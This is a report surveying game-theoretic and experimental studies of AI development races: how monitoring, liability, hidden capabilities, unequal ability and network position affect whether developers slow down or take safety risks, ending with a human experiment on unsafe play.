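The upper bound is the point at which a firm level with its rival would stop if it thought the rival's technology was frozen. That belief makes the firm as optimistic as possible about what more progress would earn, so if it still wants to stop, a firm whose rival really has stopped will want to stop too. At the upper bound, each firm therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop at once, so it has no reason to go on.

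The gap between the bounds depends on how competitive the market is. In one illustration, the firms divide a market, and a parameter γ (gamma) sets how strongly a technological lead affects their shares. The risks in this table are calculated from the illustration's hazard rate, which starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially.

| γ | Lower bound | Upper bound | Risk of disaster by each bound |
|---|---|---|---|
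| 0 (an even split whatever happens) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% and 22% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 44% and 78% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 36% and 94% |

When γ is 1, both firms stop together at the upper bound in the plotted equilibrium. So firms that observe each other perfectly and fully understand the danger do stop, but they may first accept a 78% risk of ruin. Splitting the market evenly would reduce that risk to 22%, which is a stronger argument for sharing the market than for monitoring.

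### Slow news and doubtful rivals

Fudenberg and Koh also examine the case where a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. They assume a constant hazard high enough that both firms would want to stop immediately if they could observe each other. In their illustration, measured relative to a firm's current profit, stopping together is worth 10 and racing until disaster is worth 1.18. Stopping while the rival never stops is worth 0.74, because the stopped firm loses ground while the danger continues.

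If news travels too slowly, racing forever is an equilibrium. In this example, the average delay would have to exceed 15 units of time, even though a disaster would strike after one unit on average. Delay alone must be this long to undermine restraint because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. The threshold falls if technology raises profits faster, to about four units if each unit of technology raised profit at a rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5.

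Shorter delays cause a different problem. Each firm would like to stop only after confirming that its rival has stopped, because it gains a little ground in the meantime. The firms therefore go further than they would with instant news. If news is fast enough, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay, so making monitoring ten times faster lowers this upper limit about tenfold.

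Doubt about a rival's rationality does more damage. Each firm now thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, such as a developer that doesn't believe in the danger at all. With an average delay of two units, the same illustration gives three ranges.

- If a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to ruin.
- Between about 9% and 17%, two rational firms may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
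- Above about 17%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Two rational firms may still both fail to stop, but the chance of it shrinks as trust grows. If each puts the chance that the other is rational at 50%, it is at most 4.4%.

These thresholds are low because they assume a very high hazard rate, and firms need less trust in their rival to stop racing when the technology is more dangerous. If the hazard rate is 0.6 instead of 1, firms need to put the chance that their rival is rational at about 38% before racing to ruin stops being the only equilibrium.

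Faster news can also make matters worse. Firms can coordinate by stopping together, or by one firm stopping first and waiting for the other to follow. Faster news helps a firm that stops first, since a rational rival follows sooner. But it also makes firms less willing to stop together, because they lose less by waiting for proof. If a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8%, the firms can still stop together when the average delay is above 2.3 units. When the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they race to ruin in every equilibrium. Below that, stopping first is worthwhile and the firms can coordinate again. Somewhat better monitoring can therefore be worse than poor monitoring, at least among developers who trust each other very little.

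### When developers can change speed

A firm that can restart risks less by slowing down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, each firm can change its speed at any moment. The danger comes from the leader's distance above the safety threshold, so it continues during a pause until safety work catches up. Before a disaster, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival at A₂ earns profit at the rate

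**e^(αA₁ − βA₂)**, with α (alpha) greater than β (beta) and both above zero.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. If both advance equally, both earn more.

The paper compares a racing profile, in which both firms go at full speed whatever happens, with a pacing profile. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race a little further, but then pauses until safety work or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold, they advance together at the speed of safety work, g, and face no risk.

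Whether each profile is an equilibrium depends on where what the paper calls the effective hazard falls relative to two cutoffs. The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the safety threshold would be worth the same as it is under the real, changing hazard.

| Effective hazard | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Equilibrium | Not sustainable |
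| Between the cutoffs | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and the extra growth is worth the danger to them when the hazard is below that amount. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α of growth, since its rival keeps advancing either way, so it will slow down only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α.

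With α at 2, β at 1 and g at ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the game is a stag hunt at an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. Pacing from the safety threshold is worth 0.40 to each firm per unit of current profit, and racing is worth 0.345, so both firms prefer pacing. But a firm with a small lead that slows down for a while against a rival that never slows gets 0.340 instead of 0.345, so it would rather race.

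None of the three regions is a prisoner's dilemma. Where pacing fails, the firms earn more when both race than when both pace, so racing doesn't leave them worse off, though it might well harm the public, whose losses the model omits. Wherever both firms would do better by pacing, they can sustain it because they watch each other continuously. A firm that starts racing gains almost nothing before its rival responds, and the threat to race forever after any breach is believable because racing is then an equilibrium too.

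Faster safety work helps, because raising g from ½ to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2. The effective hazard can also fall, since racing firms move above the safety threshold more slowly, but for the hazards in this model the net effect never favours racing. If the firms are already far above the threshold when they start, however, they race even under the pacing profile, because waiting for safety to catch up costs too much profit and exposes them to too much danger in the meantime.

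### What hidden capabilities do

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so rivals see progress late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. A firm can race unseen during this lag and build a lead that its rival can't erase by racing afterwards.

When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible even without a lag. Above the upper cutoff, pacing remains an equilibrium however long the lag, because even a secret lead isn't worth the danger. Between the cutoffs, provided that the hazard never rises above the upper one, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the firms can tolerate a lag of 0.61 units of time, just over half the average wait for a disaster. At a constant hazard of 0.6, they can tolerate only 0.09 units, about a twentieth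 of the average wait. With a longer lag, secrecy brings back the prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms would prefer mutual pacing but neither can trust the other to pace.

The paper suggests that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal progress. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached nearly the opposite conclusion about openness, but in their model each developer chooses only once. In this paper's model, a firm can punish a rival it sees speeding up, which deters the rival. Which conclusion fits AI depends on whether a developer could respond to a rival's breakaway before it became decisive. That isn't obvious when leads last a few months and training a model takes a large part of that time.

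### Waiting to see what happens to a rival

So far in this report, developers have benefited from a rival's restraint and been harmed by its haste. But a rival's haste can also help a developer, because the first release reveals whether that kind of system is safe. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that each decide whether to release a system now or to test it first and perhaps release it later. An unsafe system causes harm for one period, costs the firm a liability payment, and then leaves the market. If the first system released proves safe, its firm keeps the larger share of the market when the other firm enters.

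In the following example, each of the two systems has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and they are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. Serving the whole market safely for one period is worth 1, and the first mover keeps 75% of the market. If tests detect every unsafe system, the formulas in Choi and colleagues give these payoffs.

| Liability for an unsafe release | Release alone | Both test first | Both release now | Test first while the rival releases |
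|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 5.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

A liability of 4.5 makes this a prisoner's dilemma, and 5.5 makes it a stag hunt. In the stag hunt, both firms may still release early because each expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out. If liability is above 6, each firm tests before releasing, whatever the other does. A modest change in liability can therefore change the kind of agreement the firms need, or remove the need for one.

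Suppose tests detect only 70% of unsafe systems and the liability is 6.5. A firm that waits while its rival releases gets 0.20, because it learns whether the shared design is safe without taking the risk itself. If both release, they get 0.15 each. A firm that releases alone gets 0.10, and if both wait, they get 0.07 each. This is a game of chicken in which waiting is the stubborn choice and the firm that yields releases first. At a liability of 7, neither firm releases in the first period, even though each would get 0.10 if both released and gets only 0.04 when neither does.

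Similarity between rival firms' systems can either weaken or strengthen the incentive to release first. It makes a rival's release more informative, which gives a firm a reason to wait. It also raises the chance that both systems are safe and the firms split the market, which makes the first mover's larger share more valuable. When tests are good, the second effect is stronger, so firms that build on similar foundations are more likely to rush.

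All of this holds only if the other firm survives the accident and the developer can undo it by withdrawing the product. The model therefore fits chatbots that give dangerous advice better than it fits superintelligence, because nobody can wait and learn from the first unsafe release if it would ruin everyone.

### What the chief executives' statements reveal

The statements at Davos sound like those of players in a stag hunt. If Hassabis would hold back once he knew that everyone else was holding back, then restraint is his best reply to restraint. But someone who advocates a pause might still break it if they stood to gain by doing so. Amodei's answer shows only that he prefers everyone slowing down to everyone racing, as every player does in all three games. His worry about enforcement fits a prisoner's dilemma, though he may have had verification in mind, which players in a stag hunt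 also need.

By September the talk had become more specific. Amodei called for companies to pace frontier AI development, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. It also mentions an open letter in which more than 1,300 people urged the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. The signatories were requesting assurance more than punishment.

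Altman told his staff the following month that OpenAI could not give up its advantage while it waited for everyone to agree. This is consistent with his earlier support, because he was describing his reply to rivals that are still racing, and in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma the best reply to a racer is to race. His remark rules out little except a game of chicken, in which OpenAI would do better to give way.

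A developer's statement that it would slow down if others did is also weak evidence of its intentions, because a developer that planned to race would still want its rivals to slow down and would have good reason to say that it would join them. Restraint that binds everyone tends to preserve the current ranking of developers, and critics cited in the same paper warn that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents and their profits. A company near the front may support pacing for that reason alone.

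Hassabis was also asked to suppose that he knew every other competitor would pause, which is a demanding condition. The models in this section have two players, so a developer has to trust only one other. If a developer has five rivals and thinks each is 90% likely to keep a promise, independently of the others, it should expect only a 59% chance that all five will. The White House Accord adds little assurance because it doesn't cover speed.

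Developers' conduct would be better evidence, especially how they act after seeing a rival slow down. Anthropic's training delay in November gives other developers a slowdown to respond to. In the pacing profile, the leader slows down first and the follower keeps racing until it draws level. Rivals that kept racing at full speed would therefore show that they were playing a different game only if they continued after drawing level.

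## What the assumption of equal ability does

In most models of AI races, every developer has the same ability. Real developers differ, and the differences affect who takes risks, who gives up, and whether it helps to know a rival's progress. Developers can also differ in some respects but not others.

| Developers can differ in | For example |
|---|---|
| Skill | One gets more capability out of the same chips, staff and time |
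| Resources | One has more chips, staff or money |
| Starting position | One begins nearer to the finish |
| Stakes | One gains more by winning, or suffers more by losing |
| Connections | One competes with more of the others, and more of them copy it |

Economists who study contests make similar distinctions. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) separates strength (how much an extra unit of effort achieves), motivation (how much a contestant values the prize) and bargaining power.

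A model can also treat developers as equal only until chance sets their capabilities. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 model, all developers draw their capabilities from the same range, so nobody has an advantage beforehand, but one turns out to be the strongest. In Gan's baseline, the three developers have the same computing power throughout and finish at the same time. The 2013 model can therefore show how a gap in capability changes behaviour, which Gan's baseline can't. Neither covers a race in which everyone knows from the start who is likely to win.

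Theorists have good reasons to assume symmetry. If all developers are in the same position, theorists can look for an equilibrium in which they all make the same choice, which often means solving one equation instead of several. Emery-Xu and colleagues couldn't find a general formula for two unequal states that know each other's capabilities, so they relied on simulations. Symmetry also isolates the effect of incentives, because if identical developers race, differences between them can't be the reason.

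In the example with a prize of 100, suppose instead that each unit of developer A's effort counts three times as much as a unit of B's, with everything else unchanged. A then wins 75% of the time when both make the same choice.

| | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is Careful** | 75, 25 | 42.9, 45.7 |
| **A is Fast** | 73.8, 7.7 | 60, 20 |

Both developers still choose Fast at the equilibrium, and the risk of disaster is still 20%. But A no longer wants to switch to Fast when B is Careful, because A would win most of the time anyway and going Fast would put that at risk. A goes Fast only because B does. An agreement to be Careful would therefore have to bind only B, rather than both developers as in the equal race.

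If A's advantage is below 2.75 to 1, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 11 to 1, A plays Careful even though B plays Fast, and the risk falls to about 5%, all of it from B. A model with two equal developers can't show which one's conduct drives the race and which one reacts to it.

### A contest between unequals

Developers also compete by spending, and unequal ability affects spending differently. Suppose each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and each unit of effort costs 1.

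1. One more unit of effort raises A's chance of winning by B's effort divided by the square of the total effort.
2. A keeps adding effort until that increase, multiplied by the value A puts on the prize, equals the cost of 1.
3. B does the same. Comparing the two conditions shows that their efforts are in the same ratio as their values.
4. Total effort is therefore **(A's value × B's value)/(A's value + B's value)**.

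If A and B both value the prize at 100, each puts in 25 units, for a total of 50. If A values it at 150 and B at 50, A puts in 28.1 and B puts in 9.4. The total falls to 37.5, and the odds are 3 to 1 in A's favour.

The same numbers can describe a difference in ability. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, point out that a higher value for the prize is equivalent to a lower cost of effort. Suppose both developers value the prize at 100, but a unit of effort costs 2/3 for A and 2 for B. Multiplying all of a developer's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change its choices. Multiplying A's by 1.5 and B's by 0.5 gives both a cost of 1, with a value of 150 for A and 50 for B. This is the same contest as before, so A again puts in three times as much effort as B.

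In this version, though, A and B each spend 18.75, and one still wins three times as often as the other. *Simple equilibria in general contests* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2022) studies a broad class of contests in which unequal contestants make equal efforts. Similar spending by two AI companies is therefore weak evidence that they are equally able.

Value can represent ability only when developers compete by spending. In the example with a prize of 100, they compete by taking less care. The size of the prize doesn't affect a developer's best reply there, but an advantage in ability can, as it did for A. A model that represents ability by the size of the prize is therefore informative about budgets but may miss the effect of ability on safety.

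### Does inequality discourage effort?

Economists call the fall from 50 to 37.5 the discouragement effect. The usual explanation is that the weaker contestant tries less because it has little chance of winning, which lets the stronger one try less too. If this were a general rule, an AI race between unequal developers would be slower than one between equals.

Drugov and Ryvkin argue that it isn't a general rule, at least for one-round contests. The next table applies the formula above to four pairs of values.

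| Values of the prize | Favourite's effort | Underdog's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 150 and 50 | 28.1 | 9.4 | 37.5 |
| 150 and 75 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 50 |
| 200 and 100 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 66.7 |

The pairs 150 and 50, 150 and 75, and 200 and 100 are all unequal, but only one of them produces less total effort than the equal contest. The effect on total effort depends on whether one contestant became stronger, the other became weaker, or both. *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations* (Nti, 1999) found that raising the underdog's value makes both contestants try harder, while raising the favourite's value makes the favourite try harder and the underdog try less. So if a new investor doubles what the leading AI company stands to gain, total effort can rise even though its rivals try less.

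Drugov and Ryvkin find that only one of the contest models economists commonly use fits the usual story exactly, not counting versions that differ only in notation. In that model ability multiplies effort, and both contestants cut their effort from 25 to 18.75 when one is three times as able as the other. They also construct a contest in which any inequality raises total effort, because the stronger side adds more effort than the weaker side withdraws.

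The evidence from sport is mixed. Studies have found that golfers and chess players do worse when a superstar takes part, but that sprinters and swimmers do better. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* (March and Sahm, 2016) found that people in a laboratory contest tried less against a stronger opponent than against an equal, but just as hard against a weaker one. If AI companies behaved the same way, a gap in ability would reduce the follower's effort but not the leader's.

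### Falling behind and catching up

Identical developers can become unequal during a race. Suppose two of them compete for a prize of 100 that goes to the first to win two rounds, each a contest like the one above.

If each developer has won a round, the last round is an equal contest for 100, in which each puts in 25 units of effort and expects a net gain of 25. A developer that is one round ahead will therefore get 100 if it wins the next round and 25 if it loses, so winning that round is worth 75 to it. Its rival will get 25 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so winning is worth 25 to it. These stakes again make the odds 3 to 1 in the leader's favor, so one lucky round has the same effect on the odds as a threefold difference in ability. Total effort is 33 in the opening round, falls to 19 when one developer leads, and rises to 50 if the other draws level.

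Harris and Vickers (1987) found much the same pattern in *Racing with Uncertainty*, which models a patent race where progress depends partly on luck. The leader generally works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows.

Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that when luck plays no part, even a tiny head start can make the follower drop out at once if each firm can see the other's progress. The leader can respond to any spurt and stay in front. The follower keeps competing if it can jump ahead, for instance because the leader notices the spurt too late. Secrecy between AI companies may therefore keep laggards in the race.

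Drugov and Ryvkin caution that this kind of discouragement also depends on the details of the model. In some models a developer gives up as soon as it falls behind, while in others it makes a final effort to avoid losing, because losing carries its own penalty.

A laggard that stays in the race may also want to gamble. Suppose a developer is three steps behind, and both developers have time for one more project. An ordinary project moves a developer forward one step. A long shot has a 20% chance of moving it forward five steps and otherwise doesn't move it at all, so it also averages one step. If the leader chooses the ordinary project, the laggard is certain to lose if it does the same, but has a 20% chance of winning with the long shot. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Luís Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses the safer research project and the laggard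 the riskier one.

"Safer" here means only that progress is more predictable. A developer that is behind may bet on an unusual way of training models and fail without hurting anyone. The bet puts others at risk too when the quickest way to catch up is to release a system that nobody understands well.

### When a laggard is more dangerous than a close rival

Stafford and colleagues model that kind of gamble. Two states build up knowledge of a technology in three steps, and in each period a state can deploy the technology or wait. A state on the first step can deploy only a basic version that it barely understands. A state on the second step can deploy an equally powerful version more safely, or a more powerful version that is as dangerous as the basic one. A state that reaches the third step has mastered the technology and wins safely. Each state's payoff is −1 after a disaster, −e after a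 safe loss (where e is the enmity), and 0 after a safe win.

Each attempt can succeed, cause a disaster, or simply fail, in which case the race continues. We can work out in a few steps when an attempt is worthwhile.

1. Write p for the chance that an attempt ends the race in either way, d for the chance that it causes a disaster, and W for the loss that the state expects if it waits.
2. If the attempt succeeds, which has probability p − d, the state avoids the loss W.
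3. If it causes a disaster, the state loses 1 instead of W.
4. The average gain is (p − d)W − d(1 − W), which simplifies to pW − d. The state therefore deploys if **pW is greater than d**.

Suppose p is 40%, and the chance of disaster is 11% for the laggard's version and 1% for the safer version. Two states tied on the second step each expect to lose half the time if both wait, so W is e/2, and deploying the safer version is worthwhile if enmity is above 0.05. A laggard whose rival is already deploying the safer version is almost certain to lose if it waits, but its own version is so dangerous that it deploys only if enmity is above about 0.26.

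- If enmity is below 0.05, both states wait until one of them has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.
- If enmity is between 0.05 and 0.26, the laggard waits, and about 2.5% of races end in disaster. A tie is very slightly more dangerous than a gap.
- If enmity is above 0.26, the laggard gambles. About 15% of races with a gap end in disaster if the leader sticks to the safer version, compared with 2.5% of tied races.

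This seems to contradict the 2013 model, where a larger gap always makes a race with public capabilities safer, because a laggard that is far enough behind can't win even if it takes no precautions. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a less advanced system can win if it works before the leader's does. Which result applies to AI therefore depends on whether a state could gain a decisive advantage by recklessly deploying a system short of the frontier. A laggard whose system had little chance of working would still wait.

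Making a technology safer can also raise the overall risk in this model. In one of the paper's illustrations, enmity is 0.3, and neither state uses its most powerful version of the technology if that version's chance of causing a disaster is above about 20%. If the chance is below 17%, both states always use it. Under the model's rules, cutting the chance from 21% to 16% raises the overall risk in a race with a gap from about 4% to about 17%. Further safety improvements then lower the risk, because both states are already always using that version. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes delay sharing small safety improvements until they have larger ones.

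Both results also hold in examples where a disaster harms only the state that caused it and in examples with more than two states. They suggest that a third country could reduce the danger either by helping a desperate laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. This advice is hard to follow, because giving a laggard too little help could make it capable enough to gamble. Stafford and colleagues prefer reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in their model.

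### How luck changes the value of information

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the 2013 model. A state's score is still its capability minus its safety level, but a higher score now improves its chance of winning rather than guaranteeing it. The size of the improvement depends on decisiveness, m. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 5, and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

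For two states that know they are exactly level, the calculation now goes as follows.

1. If one of two level states cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4.
2. Each extra win is worth es, as in the 2013 model, where s is the safety level.
3. In the half of races that the state would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε, which costs ε/2.
4. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives **s = 2/(em)**, with a maximum of 1.

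At an enmity of 0.9, level states are 11% safe when m is 20 and 44% safe when m is 5. They are completely safe when m is below about 2.2. The next table gives the solutions to the public case for other gaps at the same enmity.

| Gap in capability | Risk of disaster without luck (2013) | Risk when m is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 41% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% |

Luck makes a close race much safer, because skimping on safety no longer guarantees a win. But it makes a very unequal race somewhat more dangerous, because the laggard now wins 16% of the time and is only about 34% safe at a gap of 1.

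Publishing capabilities can therefore give states less reason to compete if it reveals a large gap between them, or more reason if it reveals that they are level. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this to revise the 2013 result on information in three ways.

- They confirm part of it. Total ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge, however decisive the race.
- They add decisiveness to the conditions that determine whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public knowledge is safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.
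- They find that the risk disappears in both cases as m approaches zero.

In the 2013 model, the answer depended only on enmity and µ, and at these settings its formulas give both cases the same risk, about 49%. The warning against openness therefore applies to decisive races between hostile states.

The switch at 6 may not be reliable, however, because the published formula for private knowledge applies luck to the states' capabilities, whereas the contest applies it to their scores. When m is 5, a state of average capability following the formula would be 48% safe, but it could do slightly better by being about 55% safe, so the formula doesn't give an equilibrium of this contest. Solving for an equilibrium numerically gives a risk of roughly 30% under private knowledge, instead of the formula's 40%. The risk under public knowledge is 39%. If this calculation is right, luck reduces the danger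 in both cases when m is 5, but public knowledge is still more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also apply their argument to history.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private knowledge** | Low risk: South Africa's secret nuclear programme | High risk: the race for long-range missiles |
| **Public knowledge** | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

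The missile race is the most informative case. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The United States had hurried because it wrongly thought it was behind, as the model predicts for private knowledge.

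One case per cell is too few to test the model, though, and some of the cases fit it poorly. South Africa had no close rival racing to build the same weapon, so there may have been no race for its secrecy to prevent. In the missile race, a state built more weapons, which is different from skipping safety work on a new one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the atomic bomb bears more directly on decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on several sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were far more certain that a bomb would work, and American spending on the project rose to 0.4% of national income in 1944. The researchers conclude that hype about rapid and certain progress can make a race more dangerous, because developers cut corners when they think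 a small lead will decide the outcome. But the American government's greater certainty that a bomb was possible would by itself justify spending more.

### Unequal connections

Developers with the same skill, resources and stakes can still hold different positions in an industry. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues study this in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020). They use the race model by Han, Pereira and colleagues, in which developers play Safe or Unsafe and copy those who earn more. In the original version, any developer can race against any other, but Cimpeanu and colleagues place up to about a thousand developers on a network, where each races against and copies only its neighbours.

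The results hardly change when every developer has the same number of neighbours, as on a square grid, but they change a lot on a scale-free network, where most developers have few connections and a handful of hubs have many. If the race is short and the final prize is large, Unsafe play becomes much less common in the zone where everyone would earn more by being Safe.

The payoffs in Han and colleagues' race suggest why. At a risk of 60%, a hub with 20 Safe neighbours earns 1,220 per round by playing Unsafe and 1,020 by playing Safe. But neighbours see how much the hub earns and copy it. Once an Unsafe hub's neighbours have all switched to Unsafe, it earns only 616, while a Safe hub whose neighbours copy it continues to earn 1,020.

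Cimpeanu and colleagues also fix some developers as permanently Safe, beginning with the hubs, which have the most connections. In short races, this sharply reduces Unsafe play among the rest, so a regulator might achieve a lot by regulating a few companies. In very long races, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, hubs prefer Unsafe play even in some cases where everyone would do better by being Safe. Making only the largest hub permanently Safe in these races is usually enough to make everyone Safe, even where the developers would have earned more by taking risks.

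These results depend on hubs earning more than other developers. A developer's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races, so a hub earns more by taking part in more of them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the benefit of an unequal network almost vanishes. They recommend making the network more unequal, but in their model that helps only if developers with more connections also earn more and others imitate them because of it.

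The network also has little bearing on the race among the leading AI developers. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all compete with one another, so each has three rivals within that group and none is a hub. The model may fit the wider industry better, where many smaller companies watch and copy a few large ones. The model doesn't show that a race is safer when one developer is more skilled than the rest, because it assumes that all developers are equally skilled.

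### Which models fit the gaps between AI developers

Amodei estimates that leads among the American companies rarely exceed a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models is six to twelve months. By that estimate, the race among the American companies is closer than their race with Chinese developers. This is one competitor's judgment, and Amodei is also campaigning for companies to slow down, but it gives a rough idea of how large the leads are.

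Whether a few months is a small gap depends on how decisive the race is. With the decisiveness Gan assumes, a developer three months ahead of a single rival wins about 56% of the time, and one twelve months ahead wins about 71%, so neither lead comes close to settling the race. If a lead of a few weeks were enough to win, three months would be a large gap.

Whether a developer that is behind can take the lead by being less careful depends partly on how much time that would save. If dropping its precautions would save a company six months, it could overtake a rival three months ahead but not one nine months ahead. The only relevant figure so far is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, which is roughly the time one company lost to one round of extra care. Skipping all safety work might save much more.

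Models that assume level developers are a reasonable approximation of the American companies' positions in the race. These companies see each other's releases but not all of each other's internal work, so their situation falls between the public and private cases of Emery-Xu and colleagues. The danger in the public case is greatest when developers are level, so more openness about capabilities could make this race more dangerous unless it also helps the companies slow down together.

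Models with a leader and a laggard fit the race between the United States and China better than models that assume equal ability. Stafford and colleagues' warning about frustrated laggards could apply to a gap of six to twelve months combined with high enmity. American efforts to widen the gap might then make China more willing to gamble, unless the gap became so wide that a gamble had little chance of success.

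All these gaps measure position at one moment. Two companies may release equally capable models this month even if one has far more chips for training the next model or uses each chip more efficiently. A race model with equal starting positions but unequal resources or skill would fit that pair better, and a lead measured in months would be a poor predictor of who will be ahead a year later.

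## How people and language models behave in experimental races

In models of unequal races, a developer that falls behind gives up, works harder or takes a gamble, depending on the assumptions. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid people to play a small AI race and reported their choices in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). *Humans Are More Diverse*, published that August by Phu-Hoa Pham and colleagues, describes how language models play the same race.

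### A race for £2

Two strangers play online, each running a company. In every round they choose at the same time between Safe, which moves them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moves them one and a half. They then see each other's move, earnings and progress. Each round also pays a little money, on the payoff scale of Han and colleagues' earlier race model, where Unsafe earns 1.4 more than Safe whatever the rival does. From the fifth round on, every round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race takes nine rounds. The player in front at the end receives a prize of 100, worth £2, and if the players are level they split it.

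Only players who win or tie for first place risk a setback, which wipes out everything they earned in the race. A player's risk equals the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At a maximum of 60%, a player who chooses Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% risk. Losers keep their earnings from the rounds, however often they chose Unsafe.

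The next table gives the average earnings of players who never change their choice.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At a 10% risk, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe whether the rival plays Safe or Unsafe, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At the higher risks, a player does better by matching the rival's choice, as in a stag hunt.

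But players can change their choice every round, which makes a careful race hard to sustain. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe finishes half a step ahead, with a 10% risk of a setback. That player earns about 99 on average, compared with 59 for choosing Safe in every round.

### What the participants chose

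Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, and 340 of them finished the experiment. Their main regressions cover 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions from the second round on. On average, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

The researchers preregistered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected people to play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%. They also expected Unsafe play to depend on a person's taste for risk, which they measured beforehand by having each participant pick one of six coin-flip gambles. Neither prediction held up. People played Safe at almost the same rate at 60% and 90%, and their choice of gamble did not usefully predict their later behaviour.

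The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. That group played Unsafe significantly more often in a simple comparison, but the difference is not significant in the regressions. The comparison is also weaker than one between randomly assigned groups, because the two groups took part at different times and differed in where their members came from. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

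People responded strikingly little to the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which players copy whoever earns more. At the model's main setting, players choose Unsafe 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60% and 2% of the time when it is 90%. A study of this size could have missed a small difference between the two groups, but not one anywhere near that large.

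The model fits the data better if imitation is very weak and players often switch strategy at random. In the best-fitting version, a player copies someone who earns 50 more only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With that much noise, the model no longer predicts extreme behaviour at any risk level, so the better fit is not strong evidence that people were following the model's strategies.

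### Copying the rival

After their planned tests, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the simpler regressions, a rival's Unsafe move more than doubled the odds that a participant played Unsafe in the next round. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, this raises the chance of playing Unsafe to about 70%. The effect remained significant in the full regressions, which let it vary with the participant's own last move and position.

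People who opened with Unsafe tended to play it more later. This link is weaker and falls just short of statistical significance once the regressions include recent moves.

Even the main pattern, that players tend to copy their rival's last move, calls for some caution. The preregistered regression gives each pair its own baseline, so when both players choose Unsafe round after round, part of that can be counted as the pair's general tendency instead of as copying. In this regression, the estimated effect of the rival's last move is much smaller and only marginally significant (p = 0.057), and the participant's own last move is the strongest predictor. Participants who have just played Unsafe are less likely to play it again, whereas the main regressions show almost no effect of a participant's own last move.

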